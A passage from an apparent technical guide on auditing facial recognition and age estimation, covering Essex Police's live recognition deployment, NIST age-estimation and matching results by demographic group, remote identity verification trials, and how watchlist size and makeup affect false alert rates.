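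The watchlist photos behind the false alerts varied in quality. On 18 August the photo was a tiny file that the system should have rejected. On 23 August the photo was better, and the match scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. On 26 August the photo file was well above the recommended size, but it showed a missing child in profile, and the software matched it to someone else with a score of 75.46.

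No threshold the force was considering would have prevented that last alert. In the laboratory's test, no false alert scored above 61, even with 180,000 faces on the list. But the laboratory used custody photos, which normally show people from the front, while Essex watchlists also include pictures from the families and friends of missing people. An auditor should therefore copy the worst photos on the real watchlist into the test, along with typical ones.

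Before restarting, the force tightened its image rules. The software now tries to match a passing face only once the face is at least 60 pixels across, up from 50. The Essex Police (2026) procedure for live recognition also sets a minimum face size of 100 pixels for watchlist photos. That rule would exclude thumbnails but could still allow a sharp photo of someone in profile. Corsight says it has reduced the ethnic disparity and is working on further improvements.

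Deployments resumed in April 2026, still at a threshold of 55. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that the software had scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. This is encouraging for passers-by but has no bearing on the main Cambridge findings, which concerned people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed. The force has also promised quarterly reviews of alerts by age, sex and ethnicity, but these will omit the people missed because they trigger no alert. The image settings and software have changed, so the 89% and 50.7% figures no longer describe the system in use. Producing new figures would require putting known volunteers on a watchlist and having them walk past the vans again.

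## Testing facial age estimation by group

Age estimation is easier to test than a watchlist camera because the tester needs only photos and reliable birth dates, and can run the same photos through every new product. NIST has run such a test, open to developers, since September 2023, and it publishes error rates by age, sex and region of birth.

### How NIST runs the test

Developers submit their software to NIST for free, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photos it keeps private. The first report, in May 2024, covered six algorithms, and the August 2025 update covered 33 from 20 developers. Hanaoka and colleagues describe the algorithms as prototypes that may not be available as finished products, so an auditor should check that the version in use is the one NIST tested.

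The test uses about 11.5 million photos from four US government sources.

| Source | Photos | People | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications in Mexico | 6.2 million | 5.7 million | Mostly taken live at consulates; some are photos of paper photos |
| Police mugshots | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | Standard equipment, mostly sharp and well exposed |
| Immigration offices | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | Dedicated lighting, plain background, no glasses |
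| Border crossings | 2.7 million | 0.6 million | Webcam, heads often turned, faces sometimes too dark |

NIST compares groups mainly using the immigration office photos. It selects people born in 34 countries and sorts them by sex and into six regions, which gives twelve groups. The regions are East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, South-East Asia and South Asia. NIST leaves out people born in Britain, France or the United States, so the results are only indirect evidence about, for example, Black teenagers born in London.

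NIST can test an algorithm on three tasks: estimating age from one photo, deciding whether a person has reached a given age, and estimating age with the help of an earlier photo of the same person at a known age. Hanaoka (2025) reports in *FATE* that the earlier photo cut the average error from 3.0 years to 2.0 for an Idemia algorithm and from 3.0 to 2.6 for a Yoti algorithm. This could help a website that already has a dated photo of a customer, but not a shop seeing the customer for the first time.

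The yes-or-no task has produced no gain in accuracy, and several developers just compare their age estimate with the threshold. Unissey's algorithm estimates ages in whole years, and its yes-or-no version answered "yes" only when the estimate was above the threshold, so a challenge age of 25 became 26 in effect. The share of boys aged 14 to 17 who passed fell from 10.7% to 6.1%, although the age estimates had not changed. An auditor should find out how the live system treats an estimate equal to the threshold.

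NIST does not test live sessions, in which a person can move, adjust the light or try again. It also leaves out disguises, make-up, attempts to fool the camera with someone else's picture, and fallback checks. It does not set a minimum standard or certify systems.

The lack of live sessions matters because age estimates for the same face can vary by years. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000 in much the same pose, and NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures. Even the most consistent algorithms had errors that varied by about two years across these pictures. In a one-minute phone video of a NIST researcher, the estimates differed by a few years from frame to frame as he talked, smiled, frowned and took off his glasses.

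An age check that allows repeated attempts gives a minor several chances to be estimated as old enough. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, three attempts would give a 27% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who looks young in one photo usually looks young in the next. Still, an error rate measured on single photos probably understates how many minors would get through.

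### Why a low average error can hide a large gap

In the August 2025 update, the newer of two Innovatrics algorithms had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.3 years on office photos of people aged 18 to 24. Only Regula's algorithm had a lower MAE, at 2.2 years. Yet at a challenge age of 25, the Innovatrics algorithm passed 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and 22% of those born in West Africa. It passed none of the 17-year-old boys in the sample who were born in Eastern Europe.

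The next table gives the share of 17-year-olds whom four algorithms estimated to be 25 or older. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated these rates from office photos.

| Sex and region of birth | Innovatrics (2025) | Dermalog (2023) | Neurotechnology (2023) | Neurotechnology (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, East Africa | 17% | 13% | 39% | 8% |
| Girls, West Africa | 22% | 7% | 64% | 9% |
| Girls, Eastern Europe | 2% | 31% | 12% | 14% |
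| Girls, East Asia | 1.4% | 14% | 24% | 26% |
| Boys, East Africa | 2% | 10% | 76% | 12% |
| Boys, West Africa | 6% | 9% | 84% | 10% |
| Boys, Eastern Europe | 0% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Boys, East Asia | 0.4% | 7% | 36% | 37% |

Each rate comes from between 316 and 1,563 photos. The margin of error for East African girls under the Innovatrics algorithm is about four percentage points either way, so the gap between 17% and zero is too large to be due to chance. NIST also condenses the spread between groups into one number, the Gini coefficient, but it cannot show which group has the problem.

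The group with the most errors depends on the algorithm. Dermalog's algorithm passed East European girls more than four times as often as West African girls, while Innovatrics' passed West African girls more often. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a gap found in one product exists in another, or that it affects the same group more.

An update can also help some groups but not others. Between its first and second versions, Neurotechnology cut the average error rate for 17-year-olds across the twelve groups from 35% to 17%. The rate fell from 84% to 10% for West African boys but rose from 36% to 37% for East Asian boys. A developer that reported only the average could truthfully say it had halved the error, even though the rate for East Asian boys had not improved.

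Average errors also differ between groups, but by much less than the pass rates. In Hanaoka, they range from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women, well below the margin of a gate set seven years above the legal age. But a small shift in the typical estimate can multiply the number of very large overestimates, which are the errors that let underage people through.

In a hypothetical example, an algorithm overestimates ages by an average of one year in one group and three years in another. In both groups, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. The mean absolute error is then about 2.5 years in the first group and 3.5 in the second. If the pass threshold is 25, someone who has just turned 17 passes only if the algorithm overestimates their age by at least eight years. This happens about 1.0% of the time in the first group and 4.8%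 in the second. The second group's mean absolute error is about 40% higher than the first's, but its pass rate is nearly five times as high.

The real results for the Innovatrics algorithm are very similar. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, its mean absolute error was 2.4 years for boys and 3.4 for girls. It passed 0.5% of the boys and 2.4% of the girls.

Girls were more likely than boys to pass with 30 of the 33 algorithms. The exceptions were Daon's algorithm and both of Neurotechnology's. NIST also found higher average errors for women in 2014, and says the reasons are unknown. For the differences between regions, Hanaoka and colleagues point to the common view that such software does worse on groups scarce in its training photos, but they cannot check this because they do not see the training data.

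### How the result depends on true age

A 17-year-old is much more likely than a 14-year-old to look 25. The figures below are for ROC's first algorithm, submitted in November 2023, averaged over the twelve groups.

| True age | Judged to be 25 or older | Judged to be 28 or older |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| 17 | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| 18 | 13.8% | 3.7% |
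| 19 | 21.6% | 6.6% |
| 20 | 29.5% | 10.0% |

A tester can make a system look better or worse just by changing the ages in the sample. Suppose one test uses 700 photos of 14-year-olds and 100 each of 15-, 16- and 17-year-olds. At a challenge age of 25, ROC's algorithm would pass about 3.4% of them. If the test instead used 700 photos of 17-year-olds and 100 each of 14-, 15- and 16-year-olds, the same algorithm at the same challenge age would pass about 8.4%.

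Differences in age mix can also create or conceal a gap between groups. If the girls in a test are mostly 14 and the boys mostly 17, the boys may pass more often even if the software overestimates girls' ages. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that their combined rates for ages 14 to 17 come from samples with uneven numbers of each age and sex. Comparing 17-year-old girls with 17-year-old boys removes most of the problem. An auditor who needs one figure for all minors should weight the rate for each year of age by the number of minors of that age likely to try to pass the age check.

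In most of the United States the legal age for alcohol is 21, so the 18- to 20-year-olds in the table are also underage there. At a challenge age of 25, ROC's algorithm would pass nearly three in ten 20-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that, as a rough rule, raising both the legal age and the challenge age by three years leaves the error rate about the same. This holds for ROC, which passed 10.3% of 17-year-olds at 25 and 10.0% of 20-year-olds at 28, but not for Neurotechnology's first algorithm, where the two rates were 35.3% and 19.1%. An operator that changes a system's age limit from 18 to 21 should test it again.

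### Ineffectiveness and inconvenience

NIST uses two weighted averages to compare the minors who get through with the adults who are held up. It calls the first "ineffectiveness". For legal age L and challenge age T,

Ineffectiveness(T) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ FPRᵢ(T) / Σ wᵢ pᵢ, summed over every age i below L.

Here wᵢ is the share of the population aged i, and pᵢ is the chance that a person of that age tries to get past the gate. FPRᵢ(T) is the share of people aged i whom the software judges to be T or older. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the result between 0 and 1.

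The second measure, "inconvenience", has the same form but covers adults:

Inconvenience(T) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ FNRᵢ(T) / Σ wᵢ pᵢ, summed over every age i from L upwards.

FNRᵢ(T) is the share of people aged i whom the software estimates to be younger than T, and pᵢ is now the chance that an adult of that age uses the system.

Hanaoka and colleagues choose weights for a legal age of 18 by assuming that 60% of 17-year-olds would try to get in, and that the share falls steeply at each younger age, to 1.1% of 13-year-olds. They call this model ad hoc and expect analysts to replace it with local figures. The following calculation applies it to ROC's first algorithm at a challenge age of 25, with equal numbers of people at each age from 14 to 17.

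| Age | Chance of trying (pᵢ) | Chance of passing (FPRᵢ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.081 | 0.037 | 0.0030 |
| 16 | 0.221 | 0.063 | 0.0139 |
| 17 | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.0618 |
| Sum | 0.932 | | 0.0793 |

Dividing 0.0793 by 0.932 gives 0.085, so about 8.5% of the minors who try would get through. But the published figure for this algorithm is 3.0%.

The difference seems to come from an error in the formula for pᵢ. In the text, the chance of trying rises with age, but in the printed formula it falls with age, so 14-year-olds get the most weight. Calculating with the printed formula reproduces the published rates of 3.0% for ROC and 0.6% for Cognitec. The published table therefore seems to understate how many minors would pass under the assumptions in the text. At a challenge age of 28, Cognitec's published rate is 0.1%, but the weights described in the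 text give about 0.5%.

The table below shows the trade-off for ROC's first algorithm. The middle column uses the weights in the text, which require a pass rate for each year of age. Hanaoka and colleagues tabulate those averages for challenge ages 25 and 28.

| Challenge age | Minors passed, as published | Minors passed, weights in the text | Adults sent to a fallback check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 13.1% | – | 4.9% |
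| 25 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| 28 | 0.6% | 1.9% | 15.7% |
| 31 | 0.1% | – | 22.1% |

Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 cuts wrongful passes by more than three-quarters on either set of weights and sends about six more adults in every hundred to a fallback check. More accurate software gives the same protection at a lower challenge age. To hold wrongful passes among 17-year-olds to 5%, the challenge age must be 27 with this algorithm and 23 with Regula's.

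The last column understates how often a business with young customers would need a fallback check, because NIST gives every age from 18 to 71 equal weight and most people over 40 pass easily. At a bar whose customers were evenly split between ages 18, 19 and 20, a challenge age of 25 would send about 78% of them to a fallback check.

Inconvenience is also a poor measure of the software's quality. At a challenge age of 25, an algorithm that estimated every age exactly would still stop everyone aged 18 to 24, which is seven of the 54 years of age in the average, or 13%. ROC's algorithm stopped only 9.9% because it overestimates the ages of many young adults. A developer can lower this figure by making the software overestimate ages, but more minors will then pass.

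The same trade-off exists between groups. At a challenge age of 25, the Innovatrics algorithm passed 25% of 18-year-old women born in West Africa but 0.7% of 18-year-old men born in Eastern Europe. The rest of both groups had to use the fallback check. The tendency to overestimate age leaves West African girls least protected at 17 but spares some of them a delay at 18. If an audit counted only wrongful blocks, the software would appear to favour them.

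### Webcam photos compared with office photos

Photos taken for age checks in shops and on websites are seldom as well lit as those taken in an immigration office. NIST's border photos are closer to quick shots from a cheap camera. The table gives the share of 14- to 17-year-olds whom five algorithms judged to be 25 or older in each kind of photo.

| Algorithm | Boys, office | Boys, webcam | Girls, office | Girls, webcam |
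|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (2025) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Incode (2025) | 0.6% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 13.4% |
| Yoti (2025) | 0.8% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 19.7% |
| Youverse (2025) | 2.6% | 24.8% | 5.1% | 14.3% |
| Neurotechnology (2023) | 24.8% | 18.2% | 17.8% | 12.8% |

Webcam photos usually led to more wrongful passes than office photos, though the increase varied widely. Idemia's rates stayed low, while Yoti's rose nearly tenfold for boys and more than threefold for girls. Incode's and Idemia's algorithms might both look good enough for a shop if tested only on office photos, but Incode's wrongly passed about ten times as many girls as Idemia's on webcam photos.

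The type of photo can change which sex passes more often. Youverse's algorithm passed girls about twice as often as boys on office photos, but passed boys more often on webcam photos. An auditor who tested only the good office photos would have looked for harm to the wrong group.

Hanaoka and colleagues have not traced these changes to particular faults in the pictures, such as blur, darkness or the angle of the head. Glasses, which are absent from the office photos, may contribute. In the first round, four of the six algorithms made larger errors for people wearing them. The two sets of photos may also differ in the mix of ages and birthplaces, so the camera may explain only part of the change. An operator can check the effect of the camera at its own gate by photographing the same volunteers once with that camera and once under good light.

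### Results in 2026

The best algorithms have improved since the first round. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports that in May 2024, false positive rates on office photos at a challenge age of 25 ranged from 4.7% for Incode to 35.3% for Neurotechnology. These rates match NIST's averages for 17-year-olds across the twelve groups. By August 2025, an Idemia algorithm had reached 1.9%.

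A new algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest rate in the update of 15 May 2026, at 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 points, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Dermalog's first two algorithms had passed 13% and 15% of 17-year-olds, so this is a large gain if NIST calculated the figure in the same way as before. The new rate is not clearly better than Idemia's from August 2025, because the difference is smaller than the margin of error.

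Even with an average of 1.7%, the error rate for one group could be much higher. If one of the twelve groups had a rate of 12% and the other eleven had about 0.8%, the average would still be 1.7%. A buyer should therefore look up the rate for each region. NIST publishes a report card for each algorithm that plots error rates by region of birth and challenge age.

In the same May update, Innovatrics brought its average error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, and Cognitec reduced its error for East African women. These groups most needed the improvement. But the Innovatrics example from 2025 shows that average error can be a poor guide to the pass rate. The share of 17-year-old East African girls who pass at a threshold of 25 is therefore the number to check.

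Entrust's new Onfido algorithm had false negative rates of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, the lowest and second-lowest NIST had recorded. Men were thus delayed about twice as often as women. If NIST still gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, and if these rates are for a challenge age of 25, perfect software would have a false negative rate of 13%. A rate of 6.0% would then suggest that the algorithm overestimates many young women's ages. A buyer would need to know how often it wrongly passes girls before treating the low rate as an advantage.

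Developers' announcements tend to use the average error. In January 2026, Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, highlighted an MAE of 1.71 years, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. The figure is for white men aged 18 to 30, in mugshots with 120 to 199 pixels between the pupils. Tombs argues that mugshots are the closest of NIST's photos to phone selfies, which is reasonable as far as resolution goes. But white men are usually among the easier groups for these algorithms, and nobody in the sample was under 18, so the figure is of little use for judging how many girls would pass an age check.

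### Ages 13 to 16

Some services are meant only for teenagers. A chat room for 13- to 16-year-olds, for example, has to exclude both 12-year-olds and 17-year-olds. A seven-year margin can't be used here because it would be wider than the whole permitted range.

Age estimates are not precise enough to tell teenagers' ages apart well. On the Mexican visa photos in the August 2025 update, one Idemia algorithm had a mean absolute error of 1.9 years for 13-year-olds and 2.5 years for 16-year-olds. Its estimates were within three years of the true age for 81% of the 13-year-olds and 69% of the 16-year-olds. A three-year error is small for an alcohol check at 25, but it can put a 16-year-old's estimated age at 13 or 19.

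Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports October 2024 results in which a Yoti algorithm had the lowest weighted average error for 13- to 16-year-olds, at 1.88 years. Its true positive rate was 57%, so a gate for this age group that relied on the algorithm alone would have turned away about 43% of the teenagers it was meant to admit and let in 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12.

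The average error is even more misleading here than at an alcohol counter. Suppose software estimates every person's age as 15. Given equal numbers of 13-, 14-, 15- and 16-year-olds, its errors are two, one, zero and one years, an average of one year. That is lower than Yoti's average of 1.88 years, but the software would admit every adult who applied.

A milder version of this problem appears in the 2026 results. ROC (2026) advertised that the algorithm it submitted in February ranked first for average error among 13- to 16-year-olds. In the same round, the algorithm's false positive rate ranked 15th for children aged 8 to 12 and 25th for people aged 17 to 22, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. For a teenage chat room, the most serious error is probably letting an adult in, and this algorithm was far from the best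 at preventing that.

A rule with only a lower limit, such as a minimum age of 16 for social media, is a little easier because the operator can add a margin by setting a higher "challenge age". But the margin must be wide. On NIST's office photos in August 2025, even the best of the 33 algorithms needed a challenge age of 19 to hold wrongful passes among 15-year-olds to 10%, and 23 to hold them to 1%. At 23, most people aged 16 to 22 would have to prove their age in another way, and many of the youngest have no driving licence. For them, the fallback check would matter more than the accuracy of the face estimate.

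Australia faced this problem when it barred under-16s from holding social media accounts from December 2025. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing company, ran the Age Assurance Technology Trial for the Australian government. It tested products on live participants, including school pupils, so the trial covered some conditions that NIST leaves out. The trial also covered document checks and software that infers age from account behaviour. Its 2025 report concluded that outcomes for First Nations people did not differ substantially from other people's, but acknowledged that developers had too little training data on Indigenous people.

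That conclusion covers many kinds of product, and a document check that works equally well for everyone does not show that a face estimate does. NIST's data cannot supply that evidence, because none of its six regions includes Australia. To check a particular face estimator, an auditor would need to know how many First Nations 15-year-olds and how many other 15-year-olds it judged to be 16 or older.

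## Testing face recognition: matching one person and searching a list

Testing age estimation requires one photo of each person and their birth date, while testing face recognition requires pairs of photos, some showing the same person and some showing two different people. A phone, a bank's sign-up page or a passport gate compares only one pair, whereas a search repeats the comparison for everyone on a list.

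### Matching two photos

NIST's current method grew out of the 2019 study by Grother and colleagues, which used photos of 8.49 million people. False matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than the middle-aged. False non-match rates differed much less, usually by less than a factor of three. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) lists much the same patterns for today's leading algorithms, with exceptions.

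Several algorithms developed in China were already an exception in 2019, with low false match rates on East Asian faces. In its summary of the study, NIST suggested that the photos used for training might explain this, but the researchers did not investigate causes.

Grother and colleagues also criticised most academic studies for setting a separate threshold for each group, so that all groups had the same false match rate, and then comparing false non-match rates. A real gate applies one threshold to everyone. Equalising the false match rates hides how much they differ between groups at a single threshold, and that difference is larger than the one in false non-match rates.

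In *FRTE Demographics*, a web page of results for one-to-one algorithms, NIST therefore sets one threshold for each algorithm, at which its overall false match rate is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. NIST then measures the false match rate at that threshold in 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, comparing people only with others in their own group. The table gives the lowest rate, the highest rate and the ratio between them.

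Comparing strangers of the same sex and similar age makes the test harder and more realistic. Nobody would confuse the people in most random pairs, and someone who borrows a passport will pick one whose owner is of the same sex and a similar age.

NIST's slides give a finer breakdown, by country of birth, for the Innovatrics algorithm innovatrics_011 at the same overall rate of 1 in 33,000.

| People compared with others of their own group | False match rate |
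|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The worst of these rates is about 220 times the best. If a phone used this algorithm at this threshold, a Nigerian woman over 65 who picked up another such woman's phone would have about a 1 in 72 chance of unlocking it. This harms the phone's owner, who gets far less protection than the overall figure suggests. Even the Polish men's rate is twice the overall one, probably because the overall figure includes pairs of people who look nothing alike. A second algorithm, mt_003, had a rate of about 1 in 150 in the worst group NIST charted. A supplier's choice of algorithm therefore matters, but neither algorithm comes close to 1 in 33,000 for every group.

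### Why better photos fix only one of the errors

A false non-match occurs when two photos of one person look too different. NIST's page on demographic effects describes two ways a camera can cause this more often for some groups than others. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera not adjusted for height photographs very tall or very short people at an angle.

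The 2019 results show how much the camera can affect differences in error rates between groups. On police mugshots, which officers take with equipment standardised to work across races, white and African American people had the lowest false non-match rates, and Asian and American Indian people had higher ones. On border photos, which were taken more hastily, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates. An auditor who tested only the mugshots would have missed that these travellers were the most likely to be held up at the border.

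Newer algorithms tolerate more change in a face. In an example from Grother, 2014 algorithms by Cogent and NEC failed to match two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while a 2024 algorithm by Idemia and a 2025 one by Paravision matched them strongly. Taking the photo is still a weak point. In a Homeland Security trial of camera systems, three-quarters of the errors arose during photo capture and the rest during matching, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*.

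False matches instead occur when the software gives two different people's faces a high similarity score, which can happen even with flawless portraits. If the developer's training photos included few people from some group, the software may generally give higher scores to pairs of strangers from that group, and more of those scores will then cross the threshold.

Critics have faulted NIST for testing on photos that are better than those taken in everyday use. NIST replies that the gaps between demographic groups in false match rates are already large in good photos. Whether bad photos widen or narrow these gaps seems to depend on the algorithm, and nobody has fully worked this out. NIST's reply is convincing for false matches, but an operator cannot use a test on good portraits to predict how many rightful users its own camera will turn away.

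An operator who finds that false non-match rates differ between demographic groups should first check the lighting and the camera mount, while a difference in false match rates calls for a different algorithm or threshold.

### Testing the whole identity check

Face matching is only one step when someone proves their identity online. The applicant photographs an identity card and takes a selfie. The service reads the card, judges whether it is genuine, checks that the selfie shows a live person instead of a picture held up to the camera (a liveness check), and compares the selfie with the portrait on the card. If a rightful applicant fails any of these steps, the service wrongly blocks them.

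The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's sign-in service Login.gov, tested five commercial remote identity verification services from end to end. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people, who used their own phones in their own surroundings. It refers to the companies only by code names.

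| Service | Rightful applicants rejected | Margin allowed for each group | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black people and people with the darkest skin, rejected more |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None reported |

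Fatima and colleagues call a service inequitable for a group if the group's rejection rate falls outside a margin calculated by repeatedly resampling the participants. This test is lenient, since Badger could have rejected 22% of one group and still passed. Hedgehog rejected more than half of all applicants, but no group's rate fell outside the margin. The study had only 576 people with the darkest skin tones, and three services besides Dingo came close to the upper limit for that group, so a larger study might have found more gaps.

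The true rejection rates may be higher than these because the results leave out people who gave up before finishing all five checks, some of them for technical reasons. But participants never learned whether they had passed, so the study does not show how many would have succeeded on a second try. The study also did not measure fraud, so these figures would not reveal whether a service kept its rejection rate low by accepting almost anyone.

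Buyers also can't look up a product in the table, because it uses code names. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) lists TransUnion, Socure and Jumio among the companies in GSA's privacy assessment for the study, but nothing links them to the code names.

The 2024 results do not show which step caused the rejections. GSA planned to examine this next, along with whether people with newer or more expensive phones do better, and promised a final report in fiscal year 2025. Trials by the Department of Homeland Security tested the steps separately, so they provide part of the answer.

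The first of these trials took place in 2023. According to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*, 1,633 volunteers took selfies on three recent phone models, and software from 16 companies compared the selfies with the volunteers' identity documents. The median system wrongly rejected only about 0.2% of genuine pairs. For selfies taken under controlled conditions, the median rate for each demographic group ranged from zero to 0.35% and was highest for Black participants. These rates are far below GSA's 10.5%, and the gap between the groups is also small.

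Other steps did worse. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that 55% of the errors in the matching trial occurred when the software tried to extract a usable face from the document. Active liveness checks, which ask the user to do something for the camera, wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over. Passive checks, which require no action, had a median error rate of zero. The largest demographic gap in these trials was between age groups in active liveness checks, which NIST's matching tests do not include.

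Small failure rates at each step add up. Suppose 3% of rightful applicants fail to take a usable photo, 5% fail the document check, 5% fail the liveness check and 0.2% fail the match. If the failures are independent, 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.998 = 87.4% get through and 12.6% do not. That failure rate is close to those of most of GSA's services, even though the matching software in the example is nearly perfect.

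Homeland Security ran a second round in 2025, with 1,632 volunteers in the matching part, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that five of 16 matching systems met every goal, but three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine pairs. Two of six active liveness checks and eight of 12 passive ones kept wrongful rejections within the trial's limit, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Document checks did worst, with one of seven systems meeting the target for stopping fakes and a different one meeting the goal for accepting genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously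 ineffective*.

Both rounds confirm that systems should be tested with impostors who resemble the victim. In the first, impostors of the same sex and race and a similar age got through about ten times as often as random ones. In the second, the median system let them through 11 times as often. Suppliers often misjudge this difference. In the first round, Homeland Security wanted thresholds with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Against impostors from the same group, ten of the 14 systems it checked let through clearly more than that, and only two were in the expected range. A buyer who sees "1 in 10,000" in a brochure should ask which kind of impostor the figure refers to.

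Testers also have to decide how much help to give volunteers. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) describes a test in which volunteers took some selfies while a staff member checked their position and others alone, following instructions on the phone. Taking selfies alone is closer to real use. But the light in those selfies was also warmer and more frontal than in the supervised ones taken under office light, so a difference in results between the two sets could come from the lighting as well as the lack of help.

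### From one comparison to a whole list

Suppose a camera compares a passer-by with each of N people on a list, and the passer-by is not one of them. Each comparison produces a false match with probability FMR, and correctly produces none with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N correctly produce none is (1 − FMR)^N. In every other case the passer-by sets off a false alert, so

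FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

When software searches a list of N people for someone who isn't on it, the chance of a false alert is very nearly N × FMR, where FMR is the false match rate, as long as N × FMR is much smaller than 1. NIST gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software with a false match rate of one in a million. A visitor who isn't on the list then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alert.

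The next table applies the formula to false match rates from another of NIST's examples, which are 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. Each column assumes that the list contains only people of that sex.

| People on the list | False alerts per search, women | False alerts per search, men |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

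A false match rate of 1 in 100,000 is nearly harmless when unlocking a phone, but when searching a list of 10,000, it means almost one woman in ten sets off a false alert. The ratio between the sexes falls from 100 on the shortest list to about 64 on the longest because no rate can exceed 100%, even as the number of women stopped keeps rising. An auditor who reported only the ratio would therefore make the longest list look the fairest.

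The formula does not hold for all software. NIST warns that some algorithms adjust each score based on the other scores in the same search. Others arrange the list into a graph so that they can find similar faces without comparing every one. With some of these algorithms, the false alert rate stays roughly constant as the list grows, and the gaps between groups may differ from those in one-to-one tests. In 2019, Grother and colleagues found some highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. A tester therefore has to run real searches, because one-to-one results may not carry over.

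### Who is on the list

Most lists contain a mixture of groups, and each passer-by faces a different risk from each part of the list. For a person in group i,

FPIRᵢ ≈ Σ nⱼ × FMRᵢⱼ, summed over every group j on the list.

Here nⱼ is the number of people from group j on the list, and FMRᵢⱼ is the rate at which the software falsely matches someone from group i to someone from group j. False matches between groups are seldom seen, so the largest term is usually the one for the person's own group. NIST's example uses a list of 20,000 women and 80,000 men and assumes, for simplicity, that women never match men. The other rows below apply the exact formula to different mixtures.

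| Women on the list | Men on the list | False alerts, women | False alerts, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 55% | 0.2% |

The software and the length of the list are the same in every row. Putting more women on the list raises the risk of a false alert for every woman who walks past. This would happen even if the software had the same false match rate for every group. If the false match rate within each of two groups were one in a million, and a list held 10,000 people from one and 5,000 from the other, innocent people in the first group would set off twice as many false alerts per search. So when a police force lists more people from one community, everyone in that community faces a higher risk of a false alert.

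In NIST's search test, both the makeup of the list and the software affected error rates. The list contains about 350,000 people, including 94,115 East Asian women but only 17,188 East European men. With one algorithm, a search for an East Asian woman who was not on the list returned another East Asian woman 1 time in 16. The equivalent rate for East European men was about 1 in 1,300, or 80 times lower. The list had about 5.5 times as many East Asian women, so if this algorithm follows the formula, the list accounts for a factor of 5.5 and the software for the remaining factor of about 15. False matches between groups were generally at least ten times rarer than those within a group.

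Some algorithms do much better. NIST points to one whose false alert rate in every group was at most three times the rate for East European women. NIST says the rates apply only to its own list, so an auditor should use them to compare algorithms, not to predict false alert rates at a stadium.

False alert rates also vary by sex and age within a region. Grother gives figures for a Canon algorithm searching a list of 1.6 million, with the threshold set so that men aged 30 to 45 had a false alert in 1 of 1,000 searches. At that threshold, women of the same age had almost nine false alerts per 1,000 searches, and girls aged 12 to 15 had about 30.

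### The Corsight test

The National Physical Laboratory used about 180,000 custody photos in its Corsight test because differences between groups are easier to see on a long list. The table gives its results, with the false alert rates for the two shorter lists scaled down in proportion to their length. List length hardly affects how often the system recognises people on the list, so one column covers all three lists. The first row shows the laboratory's results at a threshold of 40, scaled in the same way.

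| Threshold | False alerts, 180,000 photos | 18,000 photos | 1,800 photos | Listed people recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 3,400 | 95.4% |
| 45 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 | 93.8% |
| 50 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 | 91.7% |
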